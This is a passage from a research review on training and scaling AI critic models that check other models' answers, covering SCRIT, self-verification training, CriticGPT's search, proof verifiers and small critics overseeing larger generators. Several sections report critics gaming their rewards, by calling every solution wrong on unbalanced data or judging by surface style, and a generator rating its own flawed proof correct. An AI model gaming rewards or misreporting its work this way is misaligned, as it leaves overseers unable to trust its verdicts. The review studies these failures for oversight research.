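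The choice between real and inserted errors matters for training as well as testing. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to notice when an answer misquoted a table or left out part of it. Training on real errors raised its F1 from 69.5% to 78.2%, with gains on every combination of generator and dataset. A second version, trained on errors inserted by a program, improved on answers similar to its training data but got worse on financial tables and on answers from a different kind of model.

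### A 72-billion-parameter model trained on its own critiques

OpenAI's method needs people to write and rate critiques, which becomes difficult when the answers are hard to judge. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes SCRIT, a method that trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, on its own critiques.

The model often approved wrong solutions when it critiqued them without help, so SCRIT gave it a correct solution to the same problem. The model noted the main ideas in the correct solution, checked the other solution step by step, named the first wrong step and wrote a correction. It then checked the correction, and the researchers discarded the critique if the model found an error. About half of the 665,000 critiques, which covered solutions from seven other models, passed this check. The researchers trained the model on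 170,000 of these, leaving out the correct solutions so that it would learn to critique without them.

They first measured how often a critique ended in a right answer:

| Solutions being checked | Before training | After training | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 39.7% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Half right, half wrong | 57.7% | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| The 72-billion-parameter model's own | 61.7% | 62.9% | 65.8% |

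On wrong solutions, SCRIT nearly matched o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It gained little on the trained model's own solutions. This fits the general pattern that models have trouble finding their own errors, though many of the trained model's solutions were already right, which left less to correct.

A second test also required the critic to locate the first error to within one step. SCRIT raised the score, a harmonic mean like ProcessBench's, from 37.8 to 45.0, still far below o1-mini's 58.9. The gain was smallest on PRM800K, a set of hard mathematics solutions that people had marked step by step, where the score rose only from 23.7 to 24.6.

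The filter may explain part of this weakness. It kept about 92% of critiques on school arithmetic but only 27% of those on olympiad problems. When a model trains on critiques it can already confirm, its training data includes fewer examples of the problems it does worst on.

Training on 10,000 critiques raised the rate of right answers from 53.0% to 56.8%, and training on 17 times as many raised it only to 58.3%. The score for locating errors rose less at first, from 37.8 to 40.2, and then reached 45.1 with the larger set. The researchers also had the model plant bugs in correct solutions and then critique them. With more of this data, the rate of right answers fell to 49.0%, below the untrained model's rate. The planted bugs were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables.

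The researchers also trained a model with 32 billion parameters, which allows a comparison of training with size:

| Parameters | Locating errors, before | Locating errors, after | Right answers, before | Right answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 35.8 | 41.5 | 53.9% | 56.5% |
| 72 billion | 37.8 | 45.1 | 53.0% | 58.3% |

Critique training raised the 32-billion-parameter model's error score by 5.7 points, while going from the untrained 32-billion-parameter model to the untrained 72-billion-parameter one raised it by 2. The trained smaller model beat the untrained larger one on both measures. Training improved the larger model more than the smaller one, so size still mattered when both had critique training.

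### Training models to check their own answers

In the SCRIT experiments, the models learned from written critiques. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, instead used reinforcement learning to reward models for correct verdicts on their own answers to mathematics problems. At each step, the model answered a batch of problems with known answers, a program marked its answers, and the model then judged which were right. The researchers gave it equal numbers of right and wrong answers to judge, and dropped problems on which every answer was wrong.

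For comparison, they trained copies of the same models to solve the problems, using the same number of steps and batch size. The table shows each model's average score on six sets of mathematics problems, and its accuracy in judging solutions from another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Parameters | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check | Judging, neither training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to check |
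|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The models trained only to check solutions solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them, and wrote shorter solutions. At 7 billion parameters, they used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models recognized mistakes sooner and did less pointless rechecking. As evidence, they report a test in which models had to finish a partly written solution containing planted mistakes. The model trained to check reached the right answer more often than the model trained to solve.

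Another possible explanation is that the two kinds of training are more similar than they seem. Critics often judge an answer by solving the problem themselves, so rewarding correct verdicts may also reward correct solutions. At 1.5 billion parameters, matching the usual training also required only a fairly small improvement. On one problem set, training to solve problems raised the models' score only from 52.2% to 54.2% when they voted over 32 attempts at each problem.

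Training in the other direction, from solving to checking, worked less well, but the result depended on model size. Learning to solve problems hardly changed the 1.5-billion-parameter model's judgement of another model's solutions, and it made the 3-billion-parameter model's judgement worse. It improved the 7-billion-parameter model's judgement by 4.4 points, compared with 5.0 for training to check. Chen and colleagues conclude that better generation does not lead to better self-verification. Their evidence is strong for the smallest model, whose judgement of its own answers they tracked throughout training, but the conclusion may not apply to larger ones. They tested no model above 7 billion parameters.

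Training a model to check solutions can also be a useful first stage before it learns to solve problems. Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (April 2026) with Seed-OSS-36B, ByteDance's open 36-billion-parameter model. They trained it to judge about 160,000 solutions to competitive programming problems, labeled automatically by running tests, and then to write solutions. It solved about 38% of 456 hard test problems, compared with 33% for a version that had skipped the judging stage. Both used about 70,000 tokens per solution.

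The first stage made the model much better at rejecting wrong programs. It still accepted about 96% of correct programs, while the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 78% to 89%. If the mix of right and wrong programs stayed the same, these figures imply that the share of wrong programs it rejected rose from roughly 40% to roughly 70%.

The version that learned to check programs first also had more training in total. More of the usual training might not have closed the gap, since the other version had stopped improving. But the programs that the first version checked came from earlier training runs, so it may also have learned programming techniques from them. The experiment tested only one model size, so it does not show whether a smaller or larger model would gain as much.

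### How much size training can replace

A trained critic performs about as well as an untrained model whose size is between that of the largest untrained model it beats and the smallest that beats it. In this table, "untrained" means without critique training.

| Trained critic | Largest untrained model it beat | Smallest untrained model that beat it | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion (Chen and colleagues) | 3 billion | 7 billion | Judging solutions |
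| 3 billion (Chen and colleagues) | 7 billion | None tested | Judging solutions |
| 32 billion (SCRIT) | 72 billion | None tested | Locating errors |

In the first row, training had the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters by between 2 and 4.7. In the other two, it had the same effect as multiplying it by at least 2.3. OpenAI's estimate is in pretraining compute, which grows faster than parameters because developers usually train larger models on more text. If text and parameters grow in proportion, 30 times the compute corresponds to about 5.5 times the parameters. The figures are therefore closer than they look, although they come from different tasks and very different amounts of training.

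Extending the untrained models' trend line would make the SCRIT result look more impressive but much less certain. The untrained models gained 2 points in locating errors between 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. At that rate, an untrained model would need about ten times as many parameters to match the 5.7-point gain from training. The rate of right answers gives no such estimate, because the untrained 72-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on it than the 32-billion one.

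Other trained critics have also beaten larger or more capable models. In *ScalePRM* (2025), 14-billion-parameter models trained to check each step of a solution did better than GPT-4o, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so the result does not give a size ratio. The training labels came from a 32-billion-parameter model that checked each step several times. A labeling model of the critic's own size worked nearly as well, which suggests that a critic does not always need labels from a larger model.

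A small critic can still fall well short of the model it learns from. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained open models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters to guide coding agents, using critiques written by Claude Opus 4.6. In a sample of 132 critiques, 67% of the teacher's gave correct, specific guidance, compared with 29% of the student's. Most of the student's other critiques pointed in the right direction but were too vague.

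Gandhi and colleagues then had the 4-billion-parameter critic write ten critiques at a time and trained it to prefer the best over the worst. Both stages of training helped all six agents they tested. Compared with guidance from the critic before training, the first stage raised the share of programming tasks that the agents completed by 1.2 to 14.4 percentage points, and the second added another 0.6 to 5.0 points. The benefit of training the same critic therefore depends heavily on which agent it guides. The researchers lacked the computing power to give the 8-billion-parameter critic the second stage, so its results do not show how size affects the full method.

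The evidence also conflicts on whether training helps small critics or large ones more. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, training to check added 16.7 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but only 5.0 for the 7-billion one. SCRIT helped the 72-billion-parameter model more than the 32-billion one. The smallest models may gain so much because they start near chance and need to learn what the task is.

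The training method also makes a difference. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained critics of 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion parameters to pick the one correct program from lists of two to five. The best method, which rewarded correct choices and let the critic reason at length, averaged 44%, 65% and 81% accuracy respectively, compared with 32% for random guessing. A method that needs less compute trained the critic on a fixed set of good and bad examples instead of its latest attempts. This method was 23 percentage points worse at 1.5 billion parameters, partly because the critic often failed to give a readable answer, but only 7 points worse at 14 billion. An experiment that used only this second method would have exaggerated the effect of size.

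In *Aletheia*, critics trained on programs from weaker generators lost only about 5 points on average when they checked programs from stronger generators. This drop is smaller than the one in Zhou and colleagues' grid, but the wrong programs in this test failed at least half of their test cases. When the wrong programs passed at least 70% of their tests, the best critic's accuracy fell from 88% to 67%, even though these programs came from the weaker generators.

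A general estimate would require an experiment that gives critics of at least three or four sizes the same critique training, keeps an untrained copy of each, and grades their written reasons on natural flaws. No experiment has yet done all of this. OpenAI's experiment included several model sizes, untrained models and written critiques, but its size comparison used planted bugs. Chen and colleagues scored only verdicts, SCRIT reported scores before and after training at only two sizes, and *Aletheia* compared training methods with each other, not with untrained models.

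The baseline model, which has no critique training, also changes over time. Developers now train most leading models with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and the 7-billion-parameter result suggests that this can improve a model's judgement without any training in critique. The advantage that CriticGPT had over ChatGPT in 2024 may therefore be smaller for current models. To measure it, researchers would need to take two copies of the same strong model and give one extra training on critique and the other the same amount on problem-solving.

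## Reasoning-trained critics and the effect of more computation per critique

A developer can improve a critic's critiques by training it or by using more test-time compute on each critique. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT write many versions of each critique and searched for the best. Critics built on reasoning models do some of this search within a single long analysis.

### CriticGPT's search over critiques

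A CriticGPT critique is a series of comments, each attached to a passage quoted from the answer. Without search, the trained critic wrote few comments and missed some serious problems. Force Sampling Beam Search makes it write more:

1. The procedure opens a quotation, so the critic has to pick a passage and comment on it. The critic does this four times, which gives four candidate critiques.
2. The reward model from CriticGPT's training scores the candidates, and the procedure keeps the best two.
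3. The procedure opens a new quotation at the end of each, and the critic continues each one in four ways, which gives eight more candidates.
4. Two more rounds of selecting and extending bring the total to 4 + 3 × 8 = 28.

The procedure then picks the candidate with the highest value of:

reward-model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique that quotes two passages scores 1.0 before any bonus, and one that quotes five scores 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the first totals 1.2 and the second 0.9, but a bonus of 0.3 raises the totals to 1.6 and 1.9, so the second ranks higher.

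McAleese and colleagues tried four bonuses, which produced critiques with two to five quoted passages on average. Longer critiques covered more of the serious problems but also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. A developer can adjust this tradeoff without retraining the critic. The team could not determine which setting was best for training an assistant, because testing each one would have required a separate, expensive training run.

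Search also helped ChatGPT catch more problems, but ChatGPT still made more false complaints than CriticGPT. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many problems as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones.

### How a reasoning critic works and what its reward teaches

A reasoning critic reads the question and the answer, then writes a long analysis before it lists the flaws and gives a verdict or a score. In the analysis, it usually goes through the answer step by step, often solves parts of the problem again, and may return to a step it has already accepted. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-30B, an open reasoning model, wrote about 6,000 tokens on a typical proof, and gpt-oss-120b wrote about 17,000.

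Developers who train such critics with reinforcement learning can base the reward on whether the verdict matches a known label, whether a second model confirms the critique, or whether the critique leads to a correct answer. A critic can earn any of these rewards without becoming good at finding flaws.

The simplest reward is for matching a label. Shao and colleagues had experts score proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The critic's reward was 1 − |its score − the experts' score|, so a critic that gave every proof 0.5 would always earn at least half of the full reward. Shortcuts earn even more when the training set is unbalanced. *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that critics trained on mostly wrong mathematics solutions learned to call every solution wrong. If 70% of the solutions are wrong, this earns 70% of the reward. Balancing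 the set, as they did, reduces that to 50%.

A critic can also match labels by picking up on style. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a simple rule for a set of human-graded proofs. It rejected any proof of a problem that mentioned a triangle, and accepted any other proof that contained three hyphens in a row. The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because the models that wrote the proofs were bad at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the sound proofs, separated sections with hyphens.

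To discourage invented flaws, Shao and colleagues multiplied the reward by their second model's rating of the analysis. That model checks only whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score, so an analysis that omits a flaw can still earn full marks if the others justify the score. The second model may also miss the same things the critic misses.

Rewarding a successful correction avoids having to judge the critique's wording, but it requires a question with a known answer. A critic can also earn the reward by solving the problem from scratch, as is true of *RealCritic*'s scores.

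Shao and colleagues also used extra computation to label new proofs without experts. The critic wrote several analyses of each proof, and the second model checked every reported flaw several times. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no analysis reported a real flaw, the proof received a score of 1. These labels replaced human labels in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks they agreed well with experts' judgments. However, if every analysis missed the same flaw, the next critic would learn to accept it.

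The same team found that a generator asked to write a proof and then analyze it tended to rate the proof correct, even when the separate critic easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of the generator's reward on the proof and 24% on its analysis. A generator that writes a fatally flawed proof can still earn up to 0.24 by describing the flaws accurately, but earns nothing if it rates the proof correct.

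### Training on verdicts made a critic stricter

Mahdavi and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on about 3,000 human-graded proofs, rewarding it only for matching the grades. They then tested it on 204 competition proofs, few of them sound, and on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers, where half the solutions had the right final answer. The table counts a proof as correct if it is sound, and a solution in the second set as correct if its final answer is right. It gives the share of correct solutions that the critic accepted and the critic's precision, which is the share of accepted solutions that were correct. Each verdict is the majority of five judgments.

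| Critic | Sound proofs accepted | Precision on proofs | Right final answers accepted | Precision on final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, lenient prompt | 100.0% | 22.9% | 67.4% | 60.4% |
| Untrained, strict prompt | 87.1% | 57.6% | 15.5% | 64.9% |
| Trained, lenient prompt | 94.6% | 54.0% | 17.2% | 62.6% |

Training more than doubled precision on proofs but raised it by only about two points on final answers, which is within the noise. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the critic learned to recognize the style of bad proofs, such as missing justifications, and became better calibrated without getting better at checking the mathematics.

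The table supports this, since a strict prompt had much the same effect as training. The strict prompt told the critic to accept a solution only if every step was rigorously justified, while the lenient one told it to overlook small slips. Going by the figures for final answers, training cut the share of wrong answers the critic accepted from about 44% to 10%, and the share of right answers it accepted from 67% to 17%. Balanced accuracy therefore fell from about 62% to 53%. Some right answers rest on faulty reasoning, so part of this strictness was probably justified. But a solution with a wrong answer must contain a mistake, and the trained critic was hardly better than chance at telling those solutions from ones with right answers.

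Training also made the critic less dependent on the prompt, as critics trained with the strict and lenient prompts performed similarly. Labeling errors limited what any critic could learn from these proofs. The human graders were right an estimated 90.4% of the time, and gpt-oss-120b agreed with them 87.7% of the time without training.

### A combined method for choosing a proof

The "scaling" in the title of Mahdavi and colleagues' study refers to the computation spent on choosing the best of many proofs, which they increased to millions of tokens per problem. They compared two methods. In a tournament, the critic reads two proofs at a time and picks the better one. In separate judging, the critic scores each proof on its own many times, and the proof with the highest average score wins. Neither method was consistently better on two sets of proofs. One set had only 29 problems, so a single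 problem changed the result by 3.4 points.

The best approach at scale was a knockout tournament followed by repeated judging of the survivors. With 256 proofs, for example, 240 comparisons leave 16, and judging each of those 32 times takes 512 calls, for a total of 752. Judging all 256 proofs 32 times would take 8,192 calls, and comparing every pair would take 32,640.

With gpt-oss-120b as both generator and critic, the combined method answered every problem in the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, correctly in all eight runs. On one proof problem from the 2025 US olympiad that the model could barely solve, it chose a correct proof half the time, while a simpler tournament never did. This is only one problem, but it shows that the benefit can be large when correct proofs are rare.

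Even a stronger critic accepted too many flawed proofs to be reliable when correct ones are rare. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 check 48 proofs of two harder olympiad problems, all with critical errors, and it accepted seven. Taking the majority of five verdicts didn't help, and neither did showing GPT-5 a correct solution. At that rate, if one proof in a hundred were sound and GPT-5 accepted it, it would also accept about 14 flawed ones.

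Shao and colleagues used even more computation. Their system wrote 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, which made 4,096 analyses per problem before any revision. It then paired each of the best 64 proofs with eight analyses, preferring those that reported flaws, and wrote a new proof from each pair. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 analyses. In November 2025 the system solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and each problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 analyses. The result doesn't show how many analyses were necessary.

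### Reasoning models still need critique training

A model that reasons well about problems can be a poor critic of other models' answers. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model R1. It critiqued and corrected another 7-billion-parameter model's answers to the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

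| Critic | Right before critique | Right after | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critique training | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned on its own critiques | 7 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned on R1's critiques | 7 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned on its own critiques, then reinforcement learning | 7 | 15 | 9 | 1 |

For the fine-tuning, the model critiqued its own answers, and Wang and colleagues kept only critiques that ended in the right answer. In the reinforcement learning stage, they rewarded right answers and had GPT-4o rate the model's reflections from 0 to 10. A reflection that invented an error or confirmed a wrong step could get at most 2. In a separate test on a smaller model, using both rewards worked better than either alone.

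The untrained critic scored only 6, although the same model solved about 17 of these 30 problems on average when it worked alone. It would have done far better by ignoring the other model's answers and solving each problem itself. Even the best trained critic, at 15, solved fewer than the 19 or so it could solve alone. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the critic learning to use its own solving ability rather than getting better at finding flaws. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between the critics mean little.

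Yang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on verdicts alone did little for base models, which had not been trained to write critiques. So they first had a small model write critiques with access to the correct solution, and kept those with the right verdict. They trained critics of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters to imitate these critiques, then applied reinforcement learning on verdicts.

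To use the critic, Yang and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each problem and 16 critiques of each solution. They then chose an answer by weighted vote, in which each solution adds 0.15 plus the share of its critiques that approved it to its answer's total. Suppose ten solutions give a wrong answer and 20% of their critiques approve them, while six give the right answer and 80% approve. The wrong answer gets 10 × 0.35 = 3.5 and the right one gets 6 × 0.95 = 5.7, so the right answer wins even though fewer solutions gave it. If the critiques mostly reject even the winning answer, the system can decline to answer.

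| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter generator | 7-billion-parameter generator |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| Majority of 16 answers | 55.7% | 61.8% |
| Weighted vote, critic trained by imitation | 55.5% | 62.2% |
| Weighted vote, critic also trained by reinforcement learning | 58.2% | 63.0% |

The generator and critic in each column are the same size. Critics trained only by imitation barely changed the result of a majority vote, so most of the benefit of training came from the second stage, reinforcement learning. After that stage, the 1.5-billion-parameter critic did better on the smaller generator's answers than a separate 7-billion-parameter critic, which had learned by imitating 50,000 critiques from GPT-4o and reached only 55.6%.

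### Errors that reasoning models correct silently

A critic may detect an error without mentioning it in its final text. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted a simple error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, near the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They tested Qwen3-4B and three models trained on R1's outputs, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

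In 55% to 78% of cases on school arithmetic problems, the three R1-trained models carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but then gave the right final answer. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6% of cases, while Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 43% and silently in 20%. The pattern also appeared on newly written questions, so memorized answers don't explain it. It persisted when the researchers hid the question and left the models only the faulty reasoning.

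Phan and colleagues then looked for a trace of this behavior inside the models. For 1,000 questions, they compared a model's internal activity as it wrote its final answer in runs where its reasoning was sound and runs where it had silently recovered from an error. They call the average difference the critique vector. The words most closely associated with it include "Wait", "Nope" and "However".

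Adding this vector to a model's activations while it checked solutions made it find more errors, and subtracting the vector made it find fewer. On ProcessBench, where the critic has to name the first wrong step, adding the vector raised the share of errors found by about 5 percentage points in all four models. Qwen3-4B also rejected correct solutions slightly more often. In one example, the 32-billion-parameter model checked 7 + 2 + 20 = 30 twice and approved it both times. With the vector added, it identified the correct sum, 29.

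The vector also made longer reasoning more useful. Phan and colleagues added the word "Wait" each time a model tried to stop reasoning, which helped all the models recover from inserted errors. Adding the vector improved recovery further, however many times they added "Wait". On the arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B recovered 77% of the time without the vector, almost 90% with it added and just over 50% with it subtracted.

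These experiments don't show that larger reasoning models are better critics. Qwen3-4B found more errors than any of the three larger models, which came from a different training process. The silent corrections may also be specific to planted errors. When a model's own unaltered reasoning ended in a wrong conclusion, it almost never corrected that conclusion in its final answer. On ordinary mathematics tests, adding the vector raised accuracy in seven of the 16 combinations of model and test, made no difference in seven and slightly lowered it in two.

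Silent correction also doesn't help a person who relies on the critique. The model responds to a flaw without stating it, as with the unmentioned problems that Chen and colleagues found in *RPCBench*, but here even its reasoning doesn't mention the flaw.

### Where more computation stops helping

Giving a critic more reasoning or more attempts helps only up to a point. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with known grades stayed at 84% when it used about four times as many reasoning tokens, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 72% at its lowest effort setting to 84% at its highest.

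In Mahdavi and colleagues' tests on choosing proofs, the benefit of repeated judging levelled off at around 20 to 32 judgements per proof. Combining different critics generally did no better than using the best one alone. Checking each step of a proof separately was worse overall than judging the whole proof. It accepted only 36% of sound proofs, compared with 79%, because a false alarm on any one step is enough to reject a proof.

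Gains from repeated evaluation flatten sooner when the critic keeps making the same mistake. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Kwok, Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read two attempts at a computer task and choose the successful one. It was right 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.5% when 16 were averaged. If its errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 evaluations would be right about 98% of the time. Kwok and colleagues attribute the small gain to biases that recur on the harder examples.

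Kwok and colleagues found ways to get a similar improvement with less computation. An ordinary judge gives each attempt a single score, and in about 27% of comparisons the two attempts tied. Their method instead averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each. One such evaluation matched 16 ordinary ones. Asking one question, about the task's requirements, the output or any signs of errors, gave an accuracy of 75.2% to 76.4%, and asking all three separately raised it to 78.3%. Different questions can find different flaws, whereas repeating one question mostly removes random variation.

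Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, worked out when extra verdicts from a critic help. If a system submits a random answer from those its critic accepts, its success rate can't exceed the critic's precision, however many answers it samples. Extra verdicts raise this limit only if they increase the acceptance rate for correct answers by a larger factor than for wrong ones.

Iyengar tested this with eight language models judging answers by Llama-3.1-70B, comparing a single verdict from a randomly picked model with the majority of nine such verdicts. On a set of competition mathematics problems, using nine verdicts raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. If half the generator's answers were correct, precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) would fall from 64.7% to 64.1%. A third of the wrong answers were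 each accepted by at least six of the eight critics, so the majority vote usually repeated their mistake.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the critics' verdicts differed in ways that made combining them more useful. Using nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the share of questions answered correctly by 1.2 points with four sampled answers and 4.8 points with 64. But when a verdict took as much computation as an answer, always using nine did 3.8 points worse on average than the best split of a fixed compute budget, because it left too little for sampling answers.

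### More computation or a larger critic

Few studies report both options on the same test. Mahdavi and colleagues let each critic write several judgements of a proof, hold a tournament to select the best judgement, and use that one as its verdict. This improved precision for both of the critics they tested, but less than switching to the larger critic did:

| Critic | Proofs: ordinary judging | Proofs: best judgement selected | Final answers: ordinary judging | Final answers: best judgement selected |
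|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 22.9% | 30.7% | 60.4% | 66.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.3% | 54.5% | 86.2% | 90.1% |

The extra computation added about 8 points on proofs, and using the larger critic added 23. However, the two critics come from different companies, and gpt-oss-120b wrote nearly three times as many tokens per proof, so part of the larger critic's advantage comes from longer reasoning. Selecting the best judgement also made both critics reject more sound proofs.

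*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found a smaller benefit from size. Trained critics with 32 billion parameters averaged 57.6% accuracy when choosing answers, 4.2 points higher than those with 7 billion. The difference was not statistically significant for any single pair of critics. In a separate test on hard problems, a 7-billion-parameter critic reached 50.7% when choosing among four sampled solutions, 54.3% with eight and 56.5% with 16. Training on problems from the same field had a larger effect than critic size or the number of solutions, adding 10 to 11 points at both sizes.

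Yang and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter generator and critic together reached 58.2%, slightly above the 57.3% that the 7-billion-parameter generator reached with one answer. But the small models wrote 16 answers and 256 critiques. If all these texts were about the same length, writing them took nearly 60 times as much computation as the larger model's single answer. Majority voting without critiques accounted for 6.5 of the 9 points gained.

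## Experiments with small critics checking larger models

If a small critic could reliably check a larger generator, developers could oversee new models with older or cheaper ones. Three studies from 2026 seem to support this. Two scored answers that a model had revised after reading a critique, and the third scored only verdicts.

### Changing the size of one model at a time

In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) divided the work among a generator, a critic and a refiner, which rewrites the answer using the critique. They changed the size of one model while keeping the other two at the largest size. The Qwen3 models ranged from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the Gemma 3 models from 1 billion to 27 billion.

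The five tasks were planning a day of meetings, summarizing news articles, solving logic-grid puzzles, making programs run faster and writing a missing sentence in a story. The table shows the gap between the best and worst scores when the size of each Qwen3 model changed. The last column gives the average gain from adding the 0.6-billion-parameter critic, compared with having the refiner rewrite the answer without a critique. Scores are percentages, except for the story task, which GPT-4 rated.

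| Task | Changing the generator | Changing the critic | Changing the refiner | Adding the smallest critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting plans | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 9.7 to 10.3 |
| News summaries | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 4.6 to 5.2 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 7.9 to 8.0 |
| Faster programs | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | 9.0 to 11.1 |
| Story sentences | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 3.7 to 4.0 |

The critic's size mattered least on every task, and the same was true for Gemma 3. On news summaries, though, the choice of critic still changed the score by 8 points, more than the gain from adding the smallest critic.

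To find out why the effect was so small, Yang and colleagues graded 50 critiques from the smallest critic and 50 from the largest on each task. On the logic puzzles, 64% of the small critic's critiques and 70% of the large critic's contained no misleading advice, a difference of three critiques. The larger critic's main advantage was finding more of the errors.

In one meeting plan, the generator gave Ronald 60 minutes instead of the required 75, and scheduled Nancy for 10:50, before she was free at 11:15. The small critic identified only the first mistake, while the large critic identified both. A plan that breaks any constraint scores zero, so fixing only Ronald's meeting would have left the score at zero. Yet the choice of critic changed the score on this task by at most 9 points. The 32-billion-parameter refiner also had access to the constraints, and it probably corrected some errors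 that the small critic missed.

A small refiner often made answers worse. With the generator and critic both at 32 billion parameters, 12 of the 30 combinations of task and refiner size scored below the generator's first answers. Yang and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the 0.6-billion-parameter refiner made an answer worse. In 41 cases, the critique was not misleading, but the refiner changed parts of the answer that were already right. In the other nine, it followed a misleading critique that the largest refiner did not follow.

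The setup may also have held the larger critics back. The researchers used only the easier meeting plans and puzzles, and limited every model to 700 tokens, whereas a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote thousands on each proof in Mahdavi and colleagues' tests. Even the largest critic gave misleading advice on 30% of the puzzles, so the two critics may have performed similarly partly because neither had enough tokens to work through the problems.

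### A small critic advising a larger model

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 answered a question, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini critiqued the answer, and Phi-4 revised it. The questions came from the Diamond subset of GPQA, a set of science questions, and from IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions. A question counted as solved if any of Phi-4's attempts was right.

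To measure the effect of critique quality, the researchers also reused one critique on all attempts at a question. The "best" critique came from an attempt that revision had corrected, and the "worst" came from one that revision had changed from right to wrong.

| Task | Attempts | Phi-4 alone | Phi-4-mini's critiques | Best critique reused | Worst critique reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1 | 50.5% | 52.0% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
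| Science | 4 | 74.8% | 77.3% | 80.3% | 68.2% |
| Science | 16 | 83.8% | 90.4% | 92.4% | 83.3% |
| Instructions | 1 | 61.6% | 72.1% | 73.8% | 68.3% |
| Instructions | 4 | 72.3% | 84.6% | 86.0% | 81.6% |
| Instructions | 16 | 77.8% | 90.8% | 90.9% | 88.0% |

On the science questions, Phi-4 scored 6.6 points lower with the worst critique than with none when given four attempts. But on the instruction-following task, even the worst critique raised its score by about 10 points with 16 attempts. Much of that gain may therefore come from giving Phi-4 a second look at the instructions. Jin and colleagues did not test having Phi-4 revise its answers without a critique, so the size of this effect is unknown.

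The scoring also overstates how much the critic helps on the science questions. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed at random 16 times would get the right answer at least once 99% of the time, more often than any method in the table. A critique that only made Phi-4 vary its answers would therefore raise the score. With a single attempt, where variety can't help, the critic added only 1.5 points.

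Revision also takes computation, because Phi-4 writes two texts for each critiqued attempt. Four critiqued attempts solved 77.3% of the science questions, while eight ordinary ones solved 81.3%. Critiques were still clearly worth the computation on the instruction-following task, where four critiqued attempts reached 84.6% and eight ordinary ones reached 75.5%.

The results were similar but weaker with reasoning models. Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 24 of 60 competition mathematics problems in one attempt, critiqued the answers of Qwen3-8B. The critiques raised the number of problems the larger model solved from 43 to 45 with one attempt and from 52 to 54 with 16. They made no difference with two or four attempts.

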